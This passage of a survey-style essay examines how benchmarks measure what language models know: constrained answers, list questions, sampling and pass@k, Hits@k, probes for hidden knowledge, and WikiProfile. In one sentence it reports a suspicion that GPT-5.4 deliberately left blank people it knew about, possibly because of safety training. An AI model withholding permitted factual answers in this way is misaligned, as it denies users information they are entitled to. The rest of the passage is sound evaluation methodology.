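The long list fixes the form of an answer but hardly restricts its type. A model asked who owns a station could still name a river. The gain from the first row to the second is therefore roughly the effect of fixing the form, and the gain from the second to the third is the effect of ruling out candidates. For the 70B model, fixing the form adds only 3.5 of the 13.7 points gained, and narrowing the list adds 10.2. For the 8B model, fixing the form adds 8.3 of the 12.2 points, and narrowing the list adds 3.9. The larger model probably already followed the format of the examples better, so it had less to gain from a rule about form.

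This division is only approximate, because a narrower list also affects which form of a name the model gives in some cases. The gold answer for the original broadcaster of *Doom Patrol* is "DC Universe (streaming service)". On a long enough list, "DC Universe" might also be an entry of its own, for the comics' fictional setting, and a model that stopped there would be marked wrong. A list of broadcasters would force it to complete the longer name. In such cases, narrowing the list recovers an answer the model already had.

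The rest of the gain from narrowing is harder to interpret. The list is the same for every subject, so it doesn't show which owner goes with which station. Always giving the most common object of the relation scores only 5.1 per cent on YAGO-QA and 3.4 on KAMEL, far below the 70B model's constrained scores. That model must therefore be using something it has stored about the subjects.

But the list also shows what type of answer to give and how specific to be, and it rules out many wrong answers. A model with a faint memory of a fact only has to rank the right name above the others on the list, which is closer to recognition than to recall. With the list, the 70B model's score on voice types rose from 0 to 45.3 per cent. The zero is almost certainly a problem with the form of the answers, since a model of that size should know the voice types of a few famous singers. But some of the rise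 may come from guessing, because there are few voice types and a singer's first name often rules out about half of them.

The effect of a hint is clearer in the smallest models. On KAMEL, Llama-3.2-1B rose from 0.1 to 3.4 per cent, the same score a system would get by always giving the most common object. This gain could come entirely from guessing, in which case it would count towards *f*, the points earned by luck or error. Hiding the subject, as Cao and colleagues did in their control, would give an estimate of *f* for the larger models too.

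*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) shortens the list to two answers, comparing the probabilities of the correct one and a random alternative. When they wrote freely, some small models almost never produced the right answer to questions about authors or company founders. On the two-way comparison, every model scored at least 50 per cent in every category. The paper treats this as a sign that the models' stored knowledge favors the correct answer, but a coin toss would also score 50 per cent, so only the amount above that is evidence of knowledge.

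El Hamdani and colleagues also put the list of candidates in the prompt and let the model write freely, which is possible only for relations with short lists. Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.5 per cent this way, almost as high as the 33.0 it reached under the constraint, so most of its gain may come from the information in the list rather than from the decoding method. SmolLM2-1.7B, a much smaller model, did worse with the list in its prompt (4.3 per cent) than without it (8.0). The comparison covers 3,711 questions, but the other scores given for both models are identical to their scores on the full dataset, so the scores being compared may come from different sets of questions.

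A model grader could probably have recovered part of the gain without a list. The unconstrained answers were scored by exact match alone, and the paper prints four of them. A grader would very likely accept the answer that *Doom Patrol* was on "DC Universe and later HBO Max", and it could mark "marble" for "Tuckahoe marble" either way. But it should reject Punjabi as the language of the Indian series *Choti Sarrdaarni*, which is in Hindi, so in that case the constraint did more than reword a correct answer.

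In the last example, about who made the Delta rockets, a grader that read the whole sentence would even have scored the unconstrained answer higher than the constrained one. The gold answers are Boeing, Douglas Aircraft Company, McDonnell Douglas and United Launch Alliance. Under the constraint, the model gave only McDonnell Douglas, for a precision of 1, a recall of 1/4 and an F1 of 0.4. The unconstrained answer named McDonnell Douglas, United Launch Alliance and Lockheed Martin, and mentioned a division of Boeing. Even without credit for Boeing, two of its three names are correct and it covers half the gold answers, for an F1 of 0.57.

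Four examples can't show how much of the 13.7 points a grader would recover, but grading the unconstrained answers for meaning would. Until someone does that, the 3.5 and 8.3 points gained with the long list are the best estimates of what the two Llama models lost on YAGO-QA because of how they phrased their answers. The scores with the short lists are better treated as measuring both recall and recognition.

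### Questions with several right answers

Scoring each name separately gives credit for an incomplete list but doesn't show why the list is incomplete. The model may not have stored the other answers, or it may have stopped too early.

*ListQA* (2026) tested 34 models on questions whose answers are lists. The best model scored below 37 per cent with ordinary decoding. Scores rose by 34 to 65 points when the prompt included the source of the answer, and the paper concludes that parametric knowledge is the bottleneck. The size of the rise suggests that most of the lost marks had little to do with formatting, since the models wrote much better lists when the prompt contained the information. But a source in the prompt helps equally with facts a model never stored and facts it stored but failed to recall, so the result cannot separate *s*, the share of facts stored, from *p*. Format still mattered,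 because models that retrieved more of the right items tended to follow the required format less well.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* studies a different kind of plural answer, in which sources disagree about a single fact. Its benchmark, ElephantBench, has 1,094 questions. The researchers started with web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data, reasoning that models have probably seen the facts on them less often. A language model looked for pairs of pages that gave incompatible values for the same fact, and another turned 4,127 of these conflicts into 8,254 candidate questions. The researchers kept a question only if independent sources supported both answers and human reviewers approved it.

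For example, some sources say that Mother Teresa was born on 26 August 1910 and others say 27 August. The prompt tells the model to give every value it recalls if it knows that reputable sources disagree, and to give one value if it knows only one. The answer can run to three sentences. A model grader then puts each response into one of three classes:

| Class | What the response contains |
|---|---|
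| Complete recall | All the verified answers and no wrong one |
| Partial recall | At least one verified answer, but not all, and no wrong one |
| Failed recall | No verified answer, or a wrong one |

Three people checked the grader on responses from four leading models and agreed with it on 90 to 93 per cent of them.

Kimi-K3, an open Chinese model, did best of the 32 models, with 52.4 per cent complete recall, 45.3 per cent partial and 2.4 per cent failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were about two points behind on complete recall. Kimi-K3 would therefore score almost 98 per cent on a test that accepted either answer. Its score could be much lower on a test with a single gold answer, which would reject responses that gave only the other one. Such a test might also reject some complete responses, since the SimpleQA Verified grader gives no credit to a model that names two candidates without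 choosing between them.

Larger models fail to recall anything less often, but they still leave out many answers. In the Qwen3.5 family, failed recall fell from 81.4 per cent at 2 billion parameters to 8.5 per cent at 397 billion. Complete recall rose from 1.7 to 32.3 per cent, and partial recall rose more, from 17.0 to 59.2 per cent.

The researchers call these omissions "epistemic myopia", which suggests a lack of knowledge. Some evidence for this comes from how often each answer appears on the web. They counted the pages in their collection that supported each side of a disagreement and used both counts to predict the results. With the other count held fixed, an increase of one standard deviation in log support for the rarer answer went with 15 points more complete recall. The same increase for the more common answer went with 14 points more partial recall and 10 points less failed recall.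 We would expect this pattern if models had often failed to store the rarer answer. However, the counts only approximate what each model saw in training, and a model may also be more likely to mention an alternative that many sources repeat.

A model may also omit an answer because it has good reason to reject it as wrong. The second date given for Mother Teresa's birth, 27 August, is the date of her baptism, as most complete answers explain. A model that knows this and gives only 26 August has answered correctly, but its answer counts as partial recall. Similarly, reports of a vote in the New Zealand parliament gave either 78 or 80 in favor because of a correction. No model gave both figures, and it is not obvious that a well-informed one should. Complete recall therefore measures both whether a model knows about a disagreement and whether it reports it.

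### One fact at a time or five

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) found that most of the models it tested revealed less knowledge in long answers than in short ones. We would expect the reverse if requiring one short answer hid knowledge.

The researchers chose 600 Wikipedia articles from 15 categories, half of them among the most viewed and half among the least. For each article, an OpenAI model wrote five short questions and one long question that asked for the same five facts. For example, one long question asks when the First Punic War took place, how long the Punic Wars lasted, which two powers fought, who the renowned Carthaginian general was, and what he took across Italy. The researchers checked all 3,600 questions by hand and corrected errors in 77.

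They then gave both versions to 16 open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They told the models to answer the short version in one sentence and to give a clear and concise answer to everything in the long version. A model grader marked each fact separately and agreed with a human on 92.0 per cent of the short answers and 94.8 per cent of the long ones. Every model was more accurate on the short questions except the two smallest, which did badly on both.

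For each model, 73 to 78 per cent of the facts had the same result in both versions, and more of these were wrong twice than right twice. The rest were right in only one version, usually the short one. The weights hadn't changed, so if a model gets a fact right when asked about it alone but wrong when asked about it in a group, it has probably stored the fact but doesn't always produce it. A few of these correct answers will be lucky guesses.

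Within the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3 per cent for the first fact requested to 30.1 per cent for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that keeping track of several requests puts a growing load on the model. The order of the questions could also explain some of the fall. A model that writes five questions about an article may well start with the most basic fact and move to more obscure ones, so the fifth would be harder even when asked alone. Shuffling the questions would separate the two explanations.

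The same caution applies to what they call momentum. The chance of getting the next fact right was 57 per cent after four correct facts in a row and 24 per cent after three wrong ones. Errors may lead to more errors, but a run of correct answers also suggests that the model knows the topic well. Since half the topics were popular and half obscure, such runs would appear even if each answer had no effect on the next.

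The researchers also switched off components in four of the smaller models, one at a time, to find which ones each answer depended on. When a model got a fact right in both versions, the two answers shared more of these components than when it got the fact right in only one (an overlap of 0.316 against 0.272). This might mean that the long question sometimes leads the model to retrieve the fact differently. But when only one answer is right, the two answers contain different words, which would probably depend on different components anyway.

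These results show that asking for one fact at a time can raise *p*. They don't show that a bare name is better than a sentence, because the short version allowed a full sentence.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) compares longer and shorter answers to the same question, but on different kinds of task: mathematics, reading comprehension, science and common sense problems, many of them multiple choice. Hakim gave 1,485 problems to 31 models and selected the 115 on which small models had done better than large ones. On those problems, a length limit (50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension) raised the accuracy of four larger models from 40.2 to 66.5 per cent and lowered that of three small models by about 3 points. Asking for only the final answer narrowed the gap between the larger and small models, but Hakim reports that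 accuracy fell for both groups.

Hakim attributes the gain to the length limit stopping large models from reasoning for too long. The way he chose the problems probably exaggerates the gain. He picked problems that large models had done badly on with the ordinary prompt, so almost any change of prompt would probably have improved the results. The software that extracted the final answers may also have handled short responses better. At most, the study shows that a length limit can help on some reasoning problems, and it has no direct bearing on whether a model can recall a birthplace.

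### Asking for everything

Giordano and Razniewski ask a model for every fact it knows about a subject instead of asking a specific question. In their benchmark, BeQu, each prompt names a subject that has a Wikipedia article. The model should list the facts as triples, or return an empty list if it doesn't know the subject. The full benchmark has 10,000 subjects, and the main tests use a random sample of 500.

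To check the answers, they collected text from each subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 other web pages. Precision is the share of the model's triples that this text supports. Recall is the share of triples extracted from the text that follow from what the model wrote. A model grader makes both judgements, and it agreed with people on 83 per cent of a small sample. The table gives the results for five of the 20 models, averaged over five runs.

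| Model | Supported by the texts (%) | Contradicted by the texts (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.1 | 4.7 | 26.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9 | 2.8 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.3 | 4.1 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.7 | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 44.5 | 18.2 | 6.7 |

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest recall of all 20 models, at just over a third. Its precision looks poor mainly because the texts neither support nor contradict 57 per cent of its statements; they contradict only 4.1 per cent. Some of that 57 per cent may be true. Giordano and Razniewski found that 20 web pages contained only 41 per cent of the information in 200 pages, so many true statements could lack support.

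GPT-5.4 may know more of the facts than the 26.4 per cent it recalled, because a model can leave out a fact that it would have given in answer to a direct question. The prompt suggests 50 to 100 facts for very popular subjects and as few as 5 or 10 for others, while the texts may contain many more, including details that nobody would think to mention. Asking the same models short questions about the missing facts would show how often they leave out facts they know.

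Other results from BeQu suggest that models often give no answer even when they have the knowledge. Asked about 100 people, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of them, compared with at most 16 for any other kind of subject. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that it abstained deliberately, perhaps because of safety training, rather than lacked the knowledge. With the same weights, Claude Opus 4.6 left 90 of the 500 subjects blank at its lowest reasoning setting and 15 at its highest, and its recall rose from 17.2 to 30.6 per cent.

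The number of facts requested matters less. When the prompt asked GPT-5.4 for 33 to 66 facts about popular subjects instead of 5 to 10, and for correspondingly more about obscure ones, recall rose from 20.7 to 27.9 per cent. Asking for even more brought no further gain. Precision fell from 65.9 to 53.7 per cent.

A list of permitted relations had a much larger effect. With the ordinary prompt and no reasoning, GPT-5.4 had a precision of 54.9 per cent and a recall of 24.6 per cent. Restricting it to a fixed list of relations based on the Schema.org vocabulary raised precision to 77.3 per cent but lowered recall to 11.7 per cent. Asking it to follow the same vocabulary without the list left recall at 22.2 per cent. El Hamdani and colleagues' list of names raised scores because it always contained the answer, whereas a list of relations leaves out many of the facts that an open question is meant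 to collect.

Open questions also give a model more chances to make things up. Giordano and Razniewski included 100 subjects that do not exist, such as an underground railway in Dresden. GPT-5.4 produced 213 triples about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 produced 1,944 about 43, and Llama 4 Scout produced 617 about 91.

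## Looking past the single answer: sampling, ranking and probing

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, but a test that scores only the greedy answer ignores the probabilities of the others. Greedy decoding can even miss the model's most probable answer, because it picks the most probable token at each step without comparing whole answers. Suppose a question asks for a city, and a model gives "San" a probability of 0.4 as the first token and "Paris" 0.3. After "San", it splits its probability equally between "Diego" and "Francisco", so "San Diego" and "San Francisco" each have a probability of 0.2. Greedy decoding picks "San" and so can't produce "Paris", the most probable of the three answers.

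A tester can also sample more answers from the model, read the probabilities it assigns to particular answers, ask it whether a proposed answer is correct, or examine its *activations*, the numbers its layers compute while producing an output. None of these methods changes the model's weights, so a higher score means either that the ordinary test missed some stored facts or that the new one gives more credit for guessing (*f*).

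### Drawing more answers

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) samples 20 answers to each question and uses the share that are correct to estimate how reliably the model retrieves the fact. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) uses a looser rule, under which Llama-3.1-8B has "latent knowledge" of a biomedical term if at least one of 50 samples gives the term's correct database identifier.

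The looser rule is reasonable for identifiers because they are long codes that a model would rarely produce by chance. On easier questions it would give far too much credit, since a model whose guesses are right only 5 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of being right at least once in 50 tries.

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a tester draws *N* answers to a question and *C* of them are correct, the usual estimate is

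$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{N-C}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

where the fraction is the chance that *k* answers picked from the *N* are all wrong. Pass@k can only rise as *k* grows. Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024), in *Keep Guessing?*, measured how much of that rise a simple guesser could match. For each question, their guesser lists the *k* most common answers to the same type of question in a training set, whatever the question's subject. They compared it with 1,000 samples per question from four Google models on 128 questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset of Wikidata triples turned into questions. With a large enough *k*, the guesser beat all four models.

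The result depended on the relation. The guesser beat Gemini Flash on questions about which position an athlete plays, where the training set has only 52 distinct answers. Sampling from the model did better on questions about spouses and children, the relations with the most distinct answers. The guesser has one advantage because its *k* answers are all different, while a model often repeats answers.

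On a set of mathematics problems, most of the benefit of sampling came from the first ten samples. Llama-3-70B solved 97 per cent of the problems within 1,000 samples. Ten samples followed by 990 of the guesser's answers solved 91 per cent, and the guesser alone solved 73 per cent. Yona and colleagues suspect that a model either knows an answer or can do little better than an informed guess.

### Correct words near the top of the list

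With an open model, a tester can read the probabilities directly instead of sampling. Petroni and colleagues did this for BERT, which ranked the correct object among its ten most probable words for about 60 per cent of facts and among its top hundred for 80 per cent.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, applied the idea to newer models with a measure called *Hits@k*:

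$$\text{Hits@}k = \frac{N^{k}_{\text{correct}}}{N}$$

Here *N* is the number of questions, and the numerator counts those for which at least one of the model's *k* most probable tokens matches the correct answer. They report that Llama-3-8B scored 17.2 per cent at *k* = 1 and 57.9 per cent at *k* = 5 on questions from DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia. They conclude that the model has stored far more facts than its answers show. In their main example, a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also gives a high probability to Olympia, the correct answer.

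Five attempts also give a guesser more chances, and Tao and colleagues do not report what guessing would score. Suppose that 30 per cent of the films in a test are in English, 12 per cent in French, 8 in Hindi, 6 in Spanish and 4 in Japanese. Someone who knew none of the films could list those five languages every time and score 30 per cent at *k* = 1 and 60 per cent at *k* = 5. For a relation like "child of", listing five common names would score almost nothing.

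We can't calculate the figure for DBpedia without the questions, but results on other datasets suggest it could be large. With only one guess per question, always giving the relation's most common object scored 22.0 per cent on LAMA's Wikidata facts and 5.1 per cent on YAGO-QA. The 40.7-point rise for Llama-3-8B therefore reflects both guessing and knowledge that the single answer missed, in unknown proportions.

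The matching rule adds to the problem because it counts any token that shares three consecutive characters with the correct answer. "New" matches "New Zealand" even if the model was about to write "New York", and "and" matches "Switzerland". *ConceptFormer* (2025) uses a stricter rule, which requires every token of the correct answer to rank among the top *k* at its own step.

Some of the scores are hard to believe as measures of knowledge. At *k* = 100, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 70.8 per cent on the least popular DBpedia facts. On questions about the most popular books, Llama-3-8B scored 67.8 per cent and Llama-3-70B only 44.2. Tao and colleagues argue that such differences from the usual rankings show that Hits@k measures something accuracy misses, but that may not be knowledge. The 57.9 per cent figure is also doubtful. In their detailed results, the same model at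 *k* = 5 scored 48.3 per cent for the most popular DBpedia subjects and 42.4 and 36.9 for the two less popular groups, and no average of these could reach 57.9.

A second experiment in the same paper gives better evidence, because the model had to complete an answer. The prompt allowed models to reply "unsure". When a model's top choice was "unsure" or another uninformative token, the researchers added its most probable informative token to the prompt instead and let the model continue from there. On popular DBpedia subjects, this raised Llama-3-70B's score from 11.2 to 23.0 per cent and Llama-3-8B's from 9.8 to 13.6. The smaller model's gain of 3.8 points is far smaller than its Hits@5, and some of it may come from lucky guesses that the "unsure" option had prevented.

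### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge without relying on any single answer. A model knows a fact to the extent that it can rank correct answers above plausible wrong ones. For a question *q* with a set *A* of correct answers and a set *W* of wrong ones, their measure is the share of correct-wrong pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

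$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{w \in W} \mathbf{1}\left[\,S(q,a) > S(q,w)\,\right]$$

*K* is 1 if every correct answer outranks every wrong one, and a random order averages 0.5. *S* can be any function that uses the model to score an answer, so the same model can have a different *K* under each scorer. Gekhman and colleagues compared four scorers.

Three of the scorers are "external", meaning they use only the model's output probabilities. The first is the probability that the model would write the answer in reply to the question. The second adjusts this for length, since a longer answer's probability is the product of more terms, which tends to lower the result. For the third, *P(True)*, the model is shown the question and a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is correct (A) or incorrect (B). The score is the probability of A when those are the only two choices.

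The fourth scorer, which is "internal", is a *probe*, a small classifier that estimates the probability that a candidate answer is correct. It uses the model's activations after the model has processed the question and the answer. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has *hidden knowledge* if an internal scorer gives a significantly higher average *K* than every external one.

They show how much the scorer matters with the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", put to Gemma-2-9B. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW also makes an engine called the B58. There are two correct candidates and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs:

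| Candidate | Probability of the answer | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | **3/8 = 0.375** | **2/8 = 0.25** | **5/8 = 0.625** | **8/8 = 1** |

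The first scorer ranks "Volvo" above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none. P(True) ties "Volvo Buses" with "BMW Group", and a tie gets no credit. Only the probe ranks all eight pairs correctly. However, it gives even "Volvo Buses" a probability below one half, so it would reject every candidate if we used it for yes-or-no judgments. The example is also easier than it looks, because the name "Volvo B58" contains one of the correct answers.

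For the full experiment, the researchers asked Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B roughly 1,700 questions from EntityQuestions. They chose four relations whose answers are hard to guess and usually unambiguous: a person's spouse, a book's author, a product's manufacturer and an artist's record label. Each model answered every question once with greedy decoding and 1,000 times by sampling. On 64 per cent of questions the gold answer did not come up, so the researchers added it to the candidates. A model grader then labelled each candidate correct or wrong. Its labels were very accurate in a human check, which also showed that exact match would have identified only 19 to 40 per cent of the correct answers, depending on the relation.

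The probe gave a higher *K* than any external scorer for every model and relation. On average it beat the best external scorer by 40 per cent, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. These are relative differences, so a rise in *K* from 0.5 to 0.7 would count as 40 per cent. The researchers left out the roughly 8 per cent of questions on which all of a model's samples were correct. Every scorer would have had a *K* of 1 on those, so including them would have narrowed the gap slightly.

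P(True) was always the best of the external scorers, partly because of how the researchers collected candidates. The wrong candidates are answers the model was likely enough to write, whereas an added gold answer is one it failed to write in 1,000 attempts. A scorer that uses the probability of writing the answer will therefore nearly always put the added answer near the bottom. This doesn't affect P(True), at least not directly, so comparing the probe with P(True) is more informative than comparing it with those scorers.

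### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

On 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet on 9 per cent of questions, the probe scored the gold answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never written it. The figure was 7.2 per cent under a stricter rule, which required that no correct answer appear in any wording and that the gold answer have a probability below 1 per cent.

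Luck is unlikely to explain many of these cases. The spouse questions average more than 200 candidates each, so a random order would put the gold answer first on well under 1 per cent of typical questions.

Gekhman and colleagues also tested whether the probe could improve the models' answers by choosing among the 1,000 samples:

| Method of choosing one answer | Correct, average of three models (%) |
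|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2 |
| Random sample | 13.3 |
| Most frequent sample | 22.0 |
| Most probable sample | 22.3 |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, with the gold answer added if missing | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice from the samples | 44.3 |

The probe gained 2.5 points over greedy decoding but required 1,000 samples per question. Adding the gold answer brought another 8.3 points. Users could not obtain this second gain, because the researchers had to supply the answer, but it measures how often the probe could identify a correct answer that the model had not generated.

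The last row shows that the models wrote a correct answer at least once on 44.3 per cent of questions. On about 20 per cent of questions, the samples included a correct answer but the probe scored a wrong one higher. Gekhman and colleagues, citing *Keep Guessing?*, suggest that many of these correct samples were guesses. If so, pass@1,000 would overstate what these models know by a wide margin, even on relations chosen to be hard to guess.

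A large gap in *K* did not mean a large improvement in the answers. Gemma had the widest gap but gained only 1.0 point from the probe, while Llama had the narrowest and gained 3.3. *K* counts every pair, but choosing an answer depends only on which candidate ranks first.

### What a probe might be detecting

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may pick up patterns in those examples instead of reading out what the model has stored. To reduce this risk, Gekhman and colleagues used a simple linear classifier, removed training questions that overlapped with the test, and trained mostly on questions the model could answer. For each of these questions, the correct example was the model's own greedy answer and the wrong one was sampled at a high temperature. If they had mixed questions the model could and couldn't answer, the probe might have learned to detect which questions the model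 could answer, which wouldn't help it choose between candidate answers.

This training should also have made the most surprising result harder to get. The correct training examples were answers the model was likely to write, and the wrong ones were usually less likely. A probe that had only learned to favour probable answers would have ranked an unsampled gold answer near the bottom rather than at the top.

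The probe may also have learned partly to recognise tidy database names, a shortcut that is harder to rule out. The correct training examples matched Wikidata's names exactly, apart from normalisation, while high-temperature samples can be oddly worded. Any gold answer added to the samples would also look like a database name. This shortcut would not explain why the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" above "BMW Group", but it could have helped on other questions. A classifier given only the text of each answer would show how much it helped.

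Such controls have given mixed results elsewhere. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, probes beat a classifier that used only word statistics and the lengths of the question and answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used a probe to choose among four complete answers, at least one of them right and at least one wrong. The probe chose correctly for 27 of 32 questions, against 20.7 expected by chance, but a selector that used only surface features got 24 right, and the sample was too small to show whether the probe was better.

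Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether a probe needs the model's own activations. They trained probes to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer correctly. Probes that read a different model's activations usually did about as well as those that read the model's own. The models were right or wrong together on about 80 per cent of factual questions, so a probe could do well by recognising which questions are hard for models in general. Among questions on which two models differed, probes on a model's own activations did about 5 per cent better for factual questions and no better for mathematics.

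That result is less of a concern for *K*, because *K* compares answers to the same question, and knowing that the question is hard doesn't help to rank them. It still suggests a useful control, which is to train a probe on a second model's activations as it reads the same questions and candidate answers. If that probe ranked the answers equally well, the first probe's success would tell us little about what the first model had stored.

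Another objection is that even when a probe finds real knowledge, that knowledge is not hidden. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a set of premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time. The researchers measured ranking by AUC, the chance that a random valid conclusion scores above a random invalid one. A probe reached 0.964, but the difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" reached 0.887 alone. This difference was usually larger for valid conclusions, but it favoured "yes" for all of them, valid or not. Requiring a larger difference before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent.

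On these logic questions, most of the knowledge that seemed hidden was already in the output probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage shrank to 0.008. Villuri and colleagues also found that when models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe. This was partly because the models often failed by writing fragments, which is less likely to matter when every answer is a short name.

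A bad threshold can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because *K* depends only on the order of the scores. If a model leans equally towards "correct" for every candidate, the order stays the same, so P(True) already makes most of the correction that Villuri and colleagues recommend. But P(True) uses the letters "A" and "B" as answers, which might still distort the ranking. In the logic test, some models ranked conclusions well when answering "yes" or "no" but almost exactly backwards when answering "A" or "B". P(True) uses "A" for correct, which may be less confusing. Asking for the words "correct" or "incorrect" instead might narrow the gap.

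### Recognising an answer and producing one

Even if a probe detects something the model has stored, ranking a supplied correct answer is easier than producing it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, traced this difference by teaching eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, each stated in ten different ways. The models learned to judge whether a proposed answer was right before they could give the answer themselves. With too little training, they could verify facts well above chance but almost never produce them. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly.

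The unsampled answers in *Inside-Out* could be facts in this intermediate state, where the model has learned enough to recognise the right name but not enough to write it. If so, describing the knowledge as complete but blocked from being output would be misleading, because the model might have needed more exposure to those facts in training.

A single "yes" is weak evidence even of recognition. After Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with an updated version, the models gave only the new answer when asked an open question, but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. *K* is a tougher test because the correct answer has to score higher than the wrong ones, so a model that accepts every answer equally gets no credit.

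Gekhman and colleagues compare the answers that never appeared in their samples to a word on the tip of the tongue. Linguists make a related distinction between *competence*, what a speaker knows of a language, and *performance*, how the speaker uses it on a given occasion. To show competence on a test, the test taker must also meet its *task demands*, which are everything the test requires beyond the knowledge it is supposed to measure. A closed-book question may require a model to interpret an instruction, choose a name from thousands of possibilities and write it in the expected form.

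The logic test gives a simple example of a task demand. Qwen3-8B was right 94.3 per cent of the time when it could choose only between "yes" and "no", but 84.8 per cent when it wrote freely. In 113 of its 1,200 free responses, it used neither word. The smaller 4-billion-parameter version scored 93.2 per cent when writing freely, so it looked like the better reasoner in that format.

Asking a model about its own judgement is also a task demand. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) tested what models know about language in two ways. They directly compared the probabilities a model gives to two strings, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and they asked the model which sentence is better English. Across six models, the direct method generally did as well or better, and the prompted answers agreed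 with it less as the prompts became less like ordinary word prediction. They conclude that failing such a prompt doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge.

*Inside-Out* seems to show the opposite, since P(True), a prompted judgement, beat the direct probability of the answer. But the two studies compare different things. The sentences in each of Hu and Levy's pairs differ by a word, so their probabilities differ mainly because of the grammar. The probabilities of "BMW" and "Volvo Buses" also depend on how common each name is, how many tokens it takes and how many other names the company has. P(True) avoids much of this because the model judges one candidate at a time. Hu and Levy also used different models, GPT-3 models and small Google models, which may have been worse at answering questions about text than the models of 2024. Neither method is reliably better, and a low score from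 either one can reflect its task demands.

*Inside-Out* tested for hidden factual knowledge in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and did not test larger ones because the method takes so much computation. The gap varied fourfold among the three, so we can't assume its size in today's leading models. Two sets of experiments from 2026 don't settle this either. Ashuach and colleagues tested related claims on models of up to 32 billion parameters, and Villuri and colleagues did so on models of up to 8 billion, but neither group repeated the ranking of 1,000 sampled answers.

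The four relations are also a narrow sample, chosen partly because their answers are hard to guess. The full definition of *K* averages over every wording of a question, but the experiment used only one wording for each. Some answers that never came up in 1,000 samples might have appeared if the question had been paraphrased.

Studies of outputs and activations also rarely check what was in a model's training data, a gap that *LUMOS* (2026) points out. For Gekhman and colleagues' 9 per cent, such a check could show whether the model failed to produce a fact that appeared many times in its training data, one that appeared once or twice, or one that never appeared, in which case it ranked the right name first for some other reason.

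## Separating facts that are stored from facts that can be recalled

Researchers who write a model's training data know which facts it could have stored. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) used such data to show that a model can store a fact and still be unable to produce it. They trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, on invented countries and their capitals. At first, they trained one copy only on statements such as "The capital of A is B", and the other on the same facts written as statements and in four other forms, including questions and commands. They then trained both copies in the same way on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements.

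Afterwards, both copies completed more than 99 per cent of the new statements they were tested on. Jang and colleagues then tried a list format that neither copy had seen, "- Capital of X:". The copy trained only on statements got none of the capitals right, and the other got 97.7 per cent. Without any more training, they raised the first copy's score from 0 to 91 per cent by applying a general adjustment to the activations just before the answer, which they had worked out from facts about people's birth years. An adjustment based on birth years can't contain the names of capitals, so it must have helped the model reach facts already in its weights.

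Outside researchers can't run this experiment on a commercial model because they control neither its training data nor its activations. Calderon and colleagues therefore built WikiProfile, a test that uses only a model's outputs to estimate separately how many facts it has stored (*s*) and how many of those it can produce (*p*).

### Ten tasks for each fact

WikiProfile has 2,150 facts from the opening summaries of Wikipedia articles. One is that Bobby Paterson was the bassist who formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The subject of a fact is whichever of its two entities comes first in the article, here the band, and the object is the one that comes later, here Paterson. Each fact has ten tasks:

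| Tasks | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| 1 completion | The article's text, cut off just before Paterson's name |
| 1 contextual question | The same text, with the unfinished sentence turned into a question about the bassist's name |
| 2 direct questions | A question about the bassist's name without the article, once in the article's wording and once in everyday wording |
| 2 reverse questions | A question about which band Paterson formed with the three musicians, again in both wordings |
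| 4 multiple-choice questions | Each direct and reverse question with four options |

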